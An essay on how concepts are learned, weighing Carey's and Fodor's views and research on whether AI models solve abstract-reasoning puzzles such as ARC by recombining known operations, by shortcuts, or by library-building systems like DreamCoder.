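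She also cites an experiment with Alex, an African grey parrot that Irene Pepperberg trained for over 30 years. Alex could use "one" to "six" for sets of objects, but had learned them out of order and never as a list. Pepperberg taught him to name the numerals 7 and 8, and then that 7 is bigger than 6 and 8 bigger than 7. Nobody had used the two new words for a set of objects in his training. Yet he gave the right word when experimenters first showed him seven objects and asked how many. On later trials he did better than chance with both numbers. Alex therefore did not learn these meanings by testing guesses against labelled examples, as the computer model does. But he may still have combined ideas he already had, such as "the next number" and "one more".

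Slow learning is not good evidence that a concept is missing, either. In *Introducing Mr. Three*, Tillman, Wagner and Barner (2024) tested 144 children who did not yet know the word "three". Some learned to find "the giraffe with three spots", and others learned to find the same giraffe under the name "Mr. Three". Both groups had to notice the number of spots, but the children who learned the name did significantly better. In a second experiment, with purple spots, the name made no such difference. Children can apparently see three spots well enough but have trouble working out that "three" means exactly that number rather than "several". So a child may spend months learning a word for something they can already represent. These results are weaker evidence about the concept of seven, because Carey agrees that infants can keep track of three objects.

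### Fodor's argument

Jerry Fodor, whose case for the systematic structure of thought came up earlier, argued from 1975 onwards that no learning process could do what Carey claims. Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), in *Solutions to Fodor’s Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, give a transcript of a symposium at which he summarised the argument. It goes roughly as follows:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it is and test them.
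2. Learners can state a hypothesis only in terms of concepts they already have.
3. If they can state the right hypothesis, the new concept is therefore a combination of old ones.
4. If the new concept is not such a combination, they cannot state the right hypothesis, so they cannot learn the concept.

Suppose an experimenter calls any object that is small or red a "dax". Someone who has the concepts *small*, *red* and *or* can guess this rule and check it against more objects. Someone without the concept *red* can look at any number of daxes without ever guessing it. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, compare this to a programming language. A Python programmer can write any number of new functions, but none of them lets Python express anything it could not already express.

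Fodor added that most everyday concepts are not combinations of others. Philosophers and linguists have repeatedly failed to define words in simpler terms, apart from technical ones such as "prime number". If nobody can define *dog* or *carburettor*, then nobody learns these concepts, and they must in some sense be innate. Fodor wrote in 1981 that he was not convinced himself. By 2005 he thought he could do without the premise that most everyday concepts are not combinations of others. He now argued that anyone who can think about being an unmarried man already has the concept *bachelor*, so people cannot learn even the concepts they can define. He allowed that they might acquire concepts without learning them, as some young animals do by imprinting on a parent.

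Defenders of recombination can use the first part of the argument but may not want to accept the rest. If learning can only combine old concepts, and most concepts are not combinations, people must start with a vast stock of concepts. Chollet, by contrast, suggests that a fairly small number of "atoms of meaning" accounts for most of experience.

### Which premise is wrong?

Carey agrees with Fodor that most everyday concepts are not combinations of others, but she rejects the premises that all learning is hypothesis testing and that learners can build new concepts only by logical combination. One of her counterexamples is the indigo bunting, a bird that migrates by the stars. A nestling learns to find north by storing the pattern of stars around the point about which the night sky turns, without considering several candidates and choosing among them. If researchers raise it in a planetarium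 where the sky turns about a different point, it later steers by that point instead.

This shows that some learning works without hypotheses, but not that it produces concepts. Rule and Piantadosi point out that the bird may already have a slot for north and only fill in where north is. Carey's example of a person seeing a kangaroo for the first time is closer to ordinary thought. That person immediately forms a concept of that kind of animal, even though they could not define it and may be wrong about nearly everything they noticed. Here too, the person already had a general idea, *kind of animal*, and only added an instance. Carey accepts this and calls it the easy route to new concepts. Her example of the hard route is counting, where the learner has to build the slot as well.

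*Fodor on concepts* (2013) defends Fodor by arguing that nobody can draw conclusions from examples without a range of possible conclusions to choose from, and that even W. V. O. Quine, a critic of innate ideas, agreed. Rey (2014), in *Innate and Learned*, makes the related argument against Carey that bootstrapping may explain how a concept becomes available for use, but only because the mind could already express it. Carey calls this sense of having a concept "unproblematic, but empty", because in that sense everyone is born with every concept they will ever use.

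I think Carey is right about this, and artificial neural networks show why.

By Fodor's reasoning, an untrained neural network already has every concept it could ever learn, because its designers fix the range of possible weights in advance and training only selects among them. That may be true in some technical sense, but we cannot use it to predict which problems the network will solve or how much training it needs.

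*Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo* (Deigan, 2021) disputes the revised argument's premise that anyone who thinks of something must already have the concept of it. People can succeed by luck at things they don't have the ability to do. Someone who doesn't know the code to a safe may open it by turning the dial at random, and can then write the code down. Many psychologists believe that the mind generates hypotheses partly at random. If so, a learner may stumble on the right one, find that it works, and only then keep it as a concept.

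Rule and Piantadosi concede more to Fodor than Carey does. They argue that the human mind can in principle carry out any computation, so it could not gain expressive power if it had unlimited time and memory. But they reject the assumption that time and memory are unlimited. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at once. It can't directly express a concept that takes six. But if it first builds two groups of three symbols and names each group, it can express the concept by combining the two names. They also argue that a concept without a definition can still have parts, since it may consist of simpler computations that are not themselves concepts, much as a letter in a computer's memory consists of bits.

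This is probably the most convincing answer to Fodor, but it defends concept learning by treating it as a form of recombination, so someone who holds Chollet's view could accept all of it. Carey's stronger claim, that some concepts are not combinations of anything the learner already had, still depends on what toddlers turn out to know.

### Deciding what the problem is

The other argument against recombination applies even if no new concepts are needed. In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) criticise AI programs that start from a ready-made description of a situation. They argue that perceiving a situation cannot be separated, even in principle, from thinking about it, so researchers cannot assume that a separate module will supply the description. If they are right, a program that starts with labelled parts may have skipped the hard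 work of forming that description.

Letter puzzles from Hofstadter's research illustrate this. If ABC changes to ABD, what does MRRJJJ change to? Boden lists several answers that a program gave:

| Answer | How one could arrive at it |
|---|---|
| MRRJJD | Replace the last letter with D |
| MRRKKK | Treat JJJ as one item and replace it with the next letter |
| MRRJJJJ | Read the groups as lengths 1, 2, 3 and raise the last to 4 |

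MRRKKK and MRRJJJJ both come from the rule "replace the last item with the one that follows it" and differ only in what counts as an item. For XYZ, where nothing follows Z, the program sometimes answered WYZ, which makes sense if one works backwards from the other end.

The BACON programs, which Herbert Simon's group began developing in the 1970s, rediscovered Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from the data that the original scientists had used. But their designers had told them to look for mathematical relationships, starting with the simplest. Boden notes that, on one view, the real breakthrough was to ask whether the physical world followed mathematical patterns at all.

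Grid puzzles raise the same problem. A solver whose *find-objects* function groups touching cells of one colour will split a red house with a blue door into two objects. If the task is to move the house, every program it builds from those objects will start from the wrong description. The importance of finding the right parts also fits the experiments in which people with low fluid intelligence did far better once someone had separated the parts of a puzzle for them.

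But the argument doesn't show that the solver needs concepts beyond those it already has. In a review of Hofstadter's book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, Burns (1995) raises the criticism that the designer of each program writes its "codelets", the small pieces of code that carry out its tasks, in advance. The program that solved the letter puzzles could choose between letters and groups, but people had given it the means to recognise both. A defender of recombination can therefore treat the choice of description as one more search through combinations. That search may be the harder one, particularly if the solver cannot tell that a description is wrong until it has tried to use it.

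### Is conceptual change too slow?

Matrix puzzles take minutes to solve, but learning how counting works takes well over a year, and Carey reports that Kepler, Darwin and Maxwell each needed years to arrive at their new theories. Perhaps people solve unfamiliar problems with the concepts they already have, and acquire new ones more slowly, through teaching, writing and long practice. If so, conceptual change is part of general intelligence but not of fluid intelligence, and a test such as ARC-AGI would not need to measure it.

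One reply is that the definition of fluid intelligence sets no time limit. Test designers may prefer short puzzles only because they have to test many people. Kepler had no ready-made method for explaining why the planets move, and he seems to have used ordinary reasoning. He supposed that the sun gave off a force that moved the planets, and worked out what it might be like by comparing it with light and magnetism. Years of work may consist of many short episodes like this, with each result stored for the next. Conceptual change would then fall within fluid intelligence, but it would also look more like recombination.

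Another reply is that the decisive step can be quick even when the preparation is slow. Alex took about a year to learn to name the numerals 7 and 8, and a few hours to learn their order, but then used "seven" correctly the first time anyone asked. The person who sees a kangaroo needs only a moment to form the concept, but this is a weaker example because the person already has the general idea of a kind of animal, which supplies most of the new concept.

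Insight problems seem more promising, because people solve them in minutes by describing them differently. In one well-known puzzle, a chessboard is missing two diagonally opposite corners, which leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover them? Trying arrangements gets nowhere, because there are so many. But each domino must cover one black square and one white one, and the missing corners are the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover the board.

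Someone who sees this stops thinking about where the dominoes go and starts counting colours, which changes the space they are searching. The puzzle is good evidence that redescribing a problem can be part of fluid intelligence. It is weaker evidence for Carey's view, because the solver already knew about colours and counting. A defender of her view could answer the objection with a problem that people solve in minutes using a concept they could not have expressed when they started.

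## The case that machines retrieve more than they recombine

People in this debate mostly agree that AI systems recombine what they know, whether or not they think that is enough for fluid intelligence. Sceptics doubt this and suspect that a model often solves a "new" problem because its training data contained a very similar one, or because a superficial feature of the problem reveals the answer.

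The first suspicion is about coverage, or how much of what a task needs was already in the training data. Language models learn from so much text that it is hard to tell whether a problem is new to them. The second suspicion is that they rely on shortcuts. Suppose the rule of a grid puzzle is "keep the largest object", and the largest object happens to be blue in every demonstration. A solver that keeps anything blue will get the right answer on grids like these but fail on one whose largest object is red.

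In December 2024, the day after OpenAI announced o3's score on ARC-AGI, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute asked in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* whether o3 had used the kind of abstraction that Chollet designed the puzzles to test. She sees generalising as a major purpose of abstraction, so a system that has grasped a concept should also recognise it in variations on the same puzzle and in other settings. She gave the example of a DeepMind network that learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. The network scored very highly, but it did dramatically worse when other researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels. It had apparently learned to match actions to patterns of pixels, without any concept of a paddle or a ball.

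### Learning to jump twice

The best-known early evidence for the sceptics came from SCAN, a test that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). A neural network reads a command in simple English and writes out the actions. "Jump twice and run" should give JUMP JUMP RUN, and "jump around right" should give a right turn and a jump, repeated four times.

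Recurrent networks, a common design for processing language at the time, carried out new commands perfectly when researchers chose at random which commands to leave out of training. In a harder version, the training commands used "jump" only by itself but used other verbs in combinations such as "run twice" and "walk and look". The networks then had to carry out "jump twice" and "walk and jump". *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports that their accuracy was 12.5% when they needed this kind of composition. An English speaker who knows what "run twice" means and has just learned "jump" can jump twice straight away.

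The harder version has a weakness, though, because a network that has only seen "jump" alone might reasonably treat it as a word that doesn't combine with others. Lake and Baroni later worked with Loula on a version that rearranged words the networks already knew well. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the networks generalised considerably better on this version, but the three researchers still concluded that the networks had not learned to compose. *Jump to better conclusions*, by Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), showed that SCAN did not always measure what it was supposed to, since networks that did well on it did not necessarily do well at the reverse task of working out the command from the actions.

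In 2023, Lake and Baroni themselves presented a network that succeeded where the earlier ones had failed. They trained it on a long series of small artificial languages in which word meanings kept changing, so it could not succeed by memorising them. It learned to combine new words about as systematically as people did. The failures on SCAN therefore came from how researchers had trained the earlier networks, not from a general limit on neural networks. A sceptic can reply that this network was trained on exactly the skill that the test measured. The result also doesn't show whether ordinary text gives a language model equivalent training.

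### Compounding errors

Dziri and colleagues made a similar case against large language models in *Faith and Fate* (2023). One of their tasks was multiplying numbers with several digits. A schoolchild can multiply numbers of any length by repeating a few operations, but the models' accuracy collapsed as the numbers grew. Dziri and colleagues argued that the models had matched fragments of the calculation to fragments of solutions from their training instead of learning the general procedure, and that this worked only while the fragments covered most of the problem.

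Errors compound when a model solves a problem in many steps. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes at different steps are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p* to the power *n*. At 95% per step, it completes ten steps without a mistake 60% of the time, but fifty steps only 8% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes fifty steps 95% of the time.

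This arithmetic also applies to an accountant working by hand. Falling accuracy on longer problems shows that a solver makes mistakes, but not whether it is matching fragments or following a procedure carelessly. The formula also assumes that nobody checks the work. A solver that notices a mistake can fix it before it affects later steps. Language models now write long computer-checked proofs, in which every step has to be right, partly because the checking software identifies their errors.

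### Asking models for the rule

A more direct way to look for shortcuts is to ask a solver what rule it used. Mitchell and her colleagues have done this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in the ARC format that covers 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". Each concept has ten puzzles, and each puzzle has three test grids. The designers meant the puzzles to be easy for people, but *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) still reports a large gap between people and GPT-4.

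By 2025 the gap in accuracy had closed, at least when models received the grids as text. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, gave the puzzles to several models, including four that reason at length before answering: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models received each grid either as rows of digits, with one digit per colour, or as an image. In some runs they could write and run Python code. They had to return the output grid and state the rule in words.

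With one attempt each, o3 at its medium effort setting got 77% of grids right from text, and people got 73% right from images. When o3 was given images, it got only 6% right without Python and 29% with it. The models often misjudged the size of the grid in an image, and code helped them measure it.

Members of the team then sorted the rules by hand, and at least two had to agree on each one. A rule was "correct-intended" if it captured the puzzle's intended concept, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit them. For people, the team used rules that participants had written in an earlier study. The table covers only correct grids, and the models' figures are for text input with Python available.

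| Solver | Grids correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 72% | 21% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 70% | 18% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 81% | 8% | 11% |
| People | 73% | 90% | 5% | 5% |

About 28% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that missed the point of the puzzle or was wrong. The figure for people is 10%, or 8% if the total includes the many correct answers for which the researchers had no usable rule.

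One puzzle shows a shape on top of a patterned background, and the answer is the shape by itself. A participant's written rule was to take the shape that lies over the pattern. o3's rule was to find the one colour missing from both the first row and the first column, crop the grid to the smallest rectangle containing that colour, and blank out everything else in the rectangle. This works on all the demonstrations but doesn't refer to an object. In another puzzle, the answer depends on how a shape's direction relates to a blue row, but o3 only checked whether the digit for blue appeared in the grid.

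The study also found that when o3 worked from images and got the grid wrong, its rule was still the intended one about 27% of the time. Accuracy alone can therefore make a model look worse at abstraction than it is. Producing a large grid without a mistake is hard in itself, which may explain why o3's results relative to people varied by puzzle type. It beat them by 19 percentage points on counting puzzles, where the output is often a single row or column, but trailed them by 42 points on puzzles that required removing stray cells and copying the rest.

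The rules a model states may not show how it found its answers, just as people sometimes give reasons for a decision that had nothing to do with how they made it. Beger and colleagues thought that o3's rules generally matched its grids. But 7% of its correct grids came with a rule that did not fit the demonstrations, so o3 can hardly have found those answers by applying the rule as stated.

Giving o3 images instead of text did not reduce the number of shortcuts, which counts against another possible explanation, that o3 thought in terms of digits because it had received digits. Among the grids that o3 got right from images with Python available, 31% came with an unintended or incorrect rule, slightly more than with text. This isn't conclusive either, since o3 could use Python to turn the image back into numbers.

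### Using the same rule in different ways

All these models are now well behind the best. Two studies from late 2026 test newer ones, though neither includes the strongest models available by the end of the year. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, started from the idea that someone who has understood a rule can do more with it than solve one puzzle. They took the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and asked models to do five further things with each rule:

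- write a Python program that carries it out
- decide which of five new pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

The five models solved 63% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles, but they passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58% of tasks, even though some of them had probably trained on these puzzles. On 50 new tasks the researchers made, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time. Kimi K2.5 did worst on the ordinary puzzles but passed all five tests almost twice as often as MiniMax M2.5.

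Compounding error again explains some of this drop. GPT-5.4 passed the individual tests between 74% and 85% of the time. If its results on the five tests were independent, it would have passed all five on about 34% of tasks, but it did so on 47%. Its successes therefore tended to fall on the same tasks, as one would expect if it had correctly inferred some rules and not others.

The study's most striking claim is that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but given a wrong answer on one of three other tests, the program agreed with the wrong answer only 21% of the time. That figure is less surprising than it seems, since a fully correct program cannot agree with a wrong answer. A more informative measure is how often a model that could write the program still failed another test. Depending on the model, it failed to make up a valid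 new example in 7% to 22% of such cases. Each test took place in a separate conversation, so the model could not look up its own program.

These failures may show that models understand rules only shallowly, or that they are unreliable. The researchers tried to separate the two explanations using 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had initially passed every test. Five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when a single test was repeated five times. The difference is statistically significant but small, so most of the failures look like ordinary inconsistency. Most of the models were also running at low reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all five tests on 38% of tasks when it could reason before answering, and on 22% when it could not.

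Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, looked for inconsistency on ordinary puzzles. They wrote software that generates new tasks for the 16 ConceptARC concepts and made 1,600 tasks with it, each with ten test grids. The best of the openly available models they tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid on 93% of the tasks, but all ten on only 23%.

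If the model had either found the exact rule or learned nothing on each task, it would have solved all ten grids on 63% of tasks and none on the rest. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have solved all ten on about 1% of tasks. The actual result lies between these, so the model often had a method that worked on some grids but not others. That method could have been a shortcut, or a correct rule that the model applied carelessly.

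A second experiment in the same study is evidence of shortcuts, at least in a much smaller network that Mondorf and colleagues trained from scratch. After three examples of each task, which are supposed to be enough for a person, the network solved all ten test grids on 2% of tasks. After 24 examples, that rose to 58%. With only three, it had probably learned rules that happened to fit those examples, and more examples ruled them out.

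### Easy questions, asked again

Such lapses persist even in the strongest models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. The best result was 92%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

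Sceptics argue that a model that solves one version of an easy question and fails the next has probably relied on some detail of the first. But a model that answers 97% of questions correctly would get four in a row right only 89% of the time even if its mistakes were random, so repetition alone could account for much of the drop. Kelly and colleagues also built each family of questions around one that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the test exaggerates how often models fail easy questions in general.

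The kind of mistake matters more. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. Missing the steam above a mug is a failure of perception, and it is weak evidence about whether a model can combine what it does see. But the earlier experiments in which people struggled to divide puzzles into parts suggest that perception and reasoning are not easy to separate.

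### Variables inside a language model

The strongest reply to the sceptics comes from research on what happens inside models. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3 70B represents the structure of a problem separately from its content, at least in one simple task. A model that only matched new problems to similar old ones would not need to do this.

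The model saw two complete examples of a pattern and had to finish a third. Under the ABA rule, "lamp fish lamp" and "coin tree coin" would be followed by "book rain", which the model should complete with "book". Under the other rule, ABB, the examples would be "lamp fish fish" and "coin tree tree", and the answer would be "rain". The researchers picked the words at random, so the model could not rely on having seen them together. The model was right 95% of the time.

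They traced this ability to three groups of attention heads, parts of the network that carry information from one position in the text to another. Heads in the early layers compare the words within each example and mark them by role, as A or B. Heads in the middle layers use the examples to predict which role comes next. Heads in the later layers then look up the word that has that role in the unfinished example. The roles work like variables in a program, since the same procedure works whatever words A and B stand for.

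To test this account, Yang and colleagues ran the model on pairs of texts in which the same word had different roles. In "lamp fish lamp", the last word repeats the first, while in "fish lamp lamp" it repeats the second. When they copied the output of particular heads from one run into the other, the model shifted towards the answer that the other rule required. This should not have happened if those heads carried only the word "lamp". Switching off the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to almost zero. Switching off the least important heads in the same layers had no such effect until nearly all the heads in the model were off.

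This is good evidence that the model applied a general rule to words it had never seen in that arrangement, but not that it can invent rules. Patterns like ABA are common in text, and Chollet counts recalling a known template and filling in new values as retrieval. The experiment shows that a language model can fill in a template abstractly, which is more than many sceptics would have expected, but building a new program out of several templates is a further step. The roles were also not perfectly abstract, because the heads that marked them kept some information about the particular words.

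It is also unclear how widely the mechanism applies, because Yang and colleagues studied only one model and two rules. They did find that the middle group of heads largely coincides with heads that other researchers had already linked to learning various tasks from examples, which suggests a broader use. But two rules about repeated words are a narrow basis for treating the three stages as a general account of abstract reasoning in language models, as the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) does.

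Mondorf and colleagues provide some evidence from puzzles much closer to ARC. They recorded the internal state of Qwen3.5-27B after it had read each task's examples. The states for two tasks with the same kind of operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, were more alike than those for two tasks with different operations 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. This figure hardly changed when the researchers compared only tasks whose grids looked alike, and measurements of the grids' appearance alone reached just 60%. The internal states therefore carried information about the operations beyond what the grids looked like. But nobody has altered these states to see whether the answers change, so the model may not use them to solve the puzzles. The model also solved all ten test grids on fewer than a quarter of the tasks, so representing an operation is evidently not enough to apply it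 reliably.

### People take shortcuts too

Human data cast doubt on the conclusion, which sceptics sometimes draw, that a model did not reason if it used a shortcut. People also gave unintended or incorrect rules for about one in ten of their correct ConceptARC answers, and nobody concludes from this that people can't think abstractly. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that how well people reason about a rule depends on what the rule is about. Yang and colleagues suggest that human brains may also use variables that are only approximately abstract.

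A shortcut can also be the result of recombination. o3 is unlikely to have seen its rule for extracting the shape, with its missing colour and its cropped rectangle, in any training text. It probably assembled the rule for that puzzle, as a small program, from familiar operations on rows, columns and colours. If so, the example counts against the claim that o3 merely retrieves solutions, and shows instead that o3 chose the wrong components, describing the grid by colours and positions when a person would have seen an object.

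Whether a rule is a shortcut also depends on what the puzzle's designer intended. A few demonstrations always fit many rules, and people tend to agree on one because they see the same things in a grid. A machine that starts from other components may find a different rule more natural without reasoning any less. Mitchell herself seems to allow for this. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* reported that she regards AI as a form of "alien intelligence" and thinks researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. She proposes borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since babies and animals can't explain their reasoning either.

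Those psychologists learned to be careful partly from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. It was responding to small movements by the people around it, and it failed when nobody present knew the answer. An equivalent test for o3 would put the shape's colour in the first row of the background. Applying its rule would then give no missing colour, or the wrong one. A person who started with the same rule would probably notice that the result made no sense, look at the demonstrations again and find a better rule. A model that did the same would have used a shortcut without being limited to it.

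## Whether the two can be told apart

If o3 had kept its idea of "the colour missing from the first row and the first column" and used it on other puzzles, the idea could equally be called a new concept or a new arrangement of familiar operations. Some researchers think that recombining old concepts and forming new ones are always the same process. In their view, a concept seems new when the learner would have had great difficulty building it from what it already had, so the difference depends on how hard the concept is to build and which components the learner started with.

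### Two components are enough for any program

Two simple functions, which logicians call S and K, are enough to build any computer program. Below, *x z* means "*x* applied to *z*".

```
K x y   = x
S x y z = (x z) (y z)
```

K takes two inputs and returns the first. S takes three inputs, applies each of the first two to the third, and then applies the first result to the second. The combination S K K, for example, returns any input unchanged, because S K K *x* = (K *x*) (K *x*) = *x*. Longer combinations can represent numbers, add them and repeat a step as often as necessary. Moses Schönfinkel introduced the two functions in the 1920s, and logicians later showed that together they can compute anything a computer can.

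A machine with only S and K could therefore find a program for any task that has one by trying combinations in order of length. It would need a way to recognise success, and it would have to run many candidates side by side, since some never finish. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger define fluid intelligence as solving new problems efficiently. Their reason is that, with unlimited resources, brute force could solve any task without intelligence.

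The claim that recombination is enough is trivially true if the search has no limit. It is worth debating only when its defenders specify the components and how much the solver may search. Chollet's 2019 formula does half of this, because it penalises built-in knowledge and experience but not computation.

Opponents face a similar difficulty. Carey claims that some concepts are not combinations of anything the learner already had. This cannot be true of a learner whose components are as powerful as S and K, at least if the concept is a rule that a computer could apply. It can be true of a learner with weaker components, such as the grid solver that could never rotate an object. That is why much of the argument about counting depends on which logical tools toddlers have.

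The argument from S and K also covers only what a learner can compute, not what it can perceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the example of someone who looks at a branch and names the insect on it Charlie. The speaker's language may have had no other way to pick out that insect, in which case no combination of older words could replace the name. Similarly, a grid solver that receives only the outlines of shapes cannot work out which ones are red, however good its functions are. New components can therefore enter through the senses, and both sides can accept this.

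### How much the starting language matters

The length of the shortest program for a string, *H(s)* in Chollet's formula, depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits by how much. For any two languages A and B that can each express every program, there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *s*,

```
H_A(s) ≤ H_B(s) + c
```

The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in language A that runs programs written in B. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest B program for *s* gives an A program that outputs *s*. This A program is longer than the B program only by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every *s*.

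For very long strings, the choice of language hardly matters. If the shortest B program has a billion bits and the interpreter has a million, switching languages adds at most 0.1%. But the rule of a grid puzzle might take only 50 bits in a language with suitable functions, while an interpreter for that language, written in S and K, could take thousands, so the constant added by the interpreter would make up almost all of the total length.

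The constant matters even more when a solver has to search, because each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. A 100-bit constant multiplies the search by about 10<sup>30</sup>. The theorem also leaves out how long the programs take to run. Chollet's formula divides one program length by another, so a system's score on short tasks could depend heavily on the language used to measure the solutions.

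However, a learner has to build the interpreter only once. An interpreter for a language with useful functions is like a library of those functions, and a learner that has one can keep all its later solutions short. Acquiring concepts could therefore amount to moving step by step from a poor language to a better one.

### DreamCoder

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that does this. It starts with a small set of functions and a collection of tasks, each specified by a few examples, and repeats three phases:

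1. *Solve.* It searches for programs that solve the tasks, starting with those that a neural network considers most likely.
2. *Compress.* It looks for pieces that its successful programs have in common, and adds the most useful ones to its library as new functions.
3. *Train the guide.* It trains the neural network to predict which functions a task needs. The training examples are programs it has already found and solutions to problems it makes up by combining library functions at random.

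In its compression phase, DreamCoder searches for a library that minimises the combined length of the library and the programs rewritten with it. A new function is therefore worth adding only if it shortens the programs by more than its own length.

Finding common pieces is difficult because programs that do similar things may look different. For example, DreamCoder may have one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number. It can rewrite both to share *map*, a function that does something to every item in a list. There are about 10<sup>14</sup> ways to rewrite the programs in this example, and listing them all would take centuries. Ellis and colleagues represent them compactly enough for a computer to search them in minutes.

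The compression phase enlarges the library, which makes programs shorter but adds options at each step of the search. The neural network then rules out most of those options.

In one experiment, DreamCoder learned to process lists of numbers. It first built *filter*, which keeps the items that pass a test, and used it to build a function that finds the largest number in a list. It used that function to build another that finds the *n*th largest, and then sorted lists by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. The sorting program uses five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. Written with only the original functions, the same program needs 32 calls, and blind search would take more than 10<sup>72</sup> years to find it.

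DreamCoder also learned to edit text, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.". It had ten minutes for each of 108 test problems, and solved 3.7% of them before learning and 79.6% afterwards. Its average time on the problems it solved fell from 235 seconds to 40. In another experiment, it learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data. It started with arithmetic and general functions for lists, and built the basics of vector algebra, then a general form of the inverse square law, which it used for both gravity and electric force.

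Both parts of learning, the compression phase and the neural network, were necessary. On two of the more creative kinds of task, drawing pictures and building towers of blocks, the full system solved nearly all the test problems, while versions missing either part never solved more than 60%.

The physics result is less impressive than it sounds, because Ellis and colleagues generated the data from the known laws, so DreamCoder did not have to select what to measure. Critics made the same objection to the BACON programs. DreamCoder also learned each subject separately, from tasks the researchers had chosen. But recombination alone gave it functions that neither its designers nor its starting library had supplied.

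Ellis and colleagues write that equivalent programs "could in principle be written in the starting language", but that the learner would never find them in a reasonable time. In their most extreme test, they gave DreamCoder little more than the basic functions of a 1959 programming language, including recursion, which lets a program call itself. DreamCoder could therefore already express any computable function on lists. Yet it needed about a year of processor time to solve 20 exercises typical of beginner programming classes. By then, it had built much of the standard toolkit of modern functional programming.

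### What a name saves

An invented example shows where the savings come from. Suppose a grid solver has 64 components, so specifying one takes 6 bits. If its procedure for growing an object from a single cell uses six components, specifying the procedure takes 36 bits, not counting the information about how the components connect. Specifying it in each of 20 tasks takes 720 bits.

Now suppose the solver stores the procedure under the name *find-objects*. The definition takes 36 bits, but only once. With 65 components to choose from, each use of the name takes slightly more than 6 bits, so 20 uses take about 120 bits and the total is about 157. The new entry also adds about 0.02 bits to each use of every other component, but that would cancel the saving only if the solver's programs used other components some 25,000 times.

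The effect on blind search is much larger:

| | Without the name | With the name |
|---|---|---|
| Bits spent on the procedure in 20 tasks | 720 | about 157 |
| Candidates when a task needs only the procedure | 64<sup>6</sup>, about 70 billion | 65 |
| Candidates when it needs two more components | 64<sup>8</sup>, about 280 trillion | 65<sup>3</sup>, about 275,000 |

At a million candidates per second, the search in the last row takes almost nine years without the name and less than a third of a second with it.

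The solver still has to find the procedure once, which takes up to 70 billion tries if it searches for all six components together. But it can also find the procedure in stages. Suppose one easier task needs only the first three components and another needs only the last three. The solver finds each half in fewer than 275,000 tries, stores both, and then combines them by trying about 4,400 pairs, for a total of about 540,000 tries. This works only if each half is useful by itself, since otherwise the solver would not store it. The order in which a learner meets problems may therefore determine whether it ever acquires a concept.

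A learner must also choose what to store before it knows what it will need. DreamCoder keeps whatever shortens the programs it has already found. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, tested whether people do the same. They used a standard measure of how useful a set of stored fragments is:

```
utility = sum over fragments of  (size × number of programs that use it)
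```

For *find-objects*, this gives 6 × 20 = 120. A program doesn't count if the fragment appears in it only as part of another stored fragment.

Sixty people built black-and-white patterns on a 10-by-10 grid by adding, subtracting and reflecting simple shapes. They could save anything they made along the way as a "helper" for later patterns. For half of the participants, each pattern extended an earlier one, so it made sense to save finished patterns. The others received groups of four patterns that shared a hidden part. No finished pattern was a shortcut to another in its group, so the best thing to save was the hidden part.

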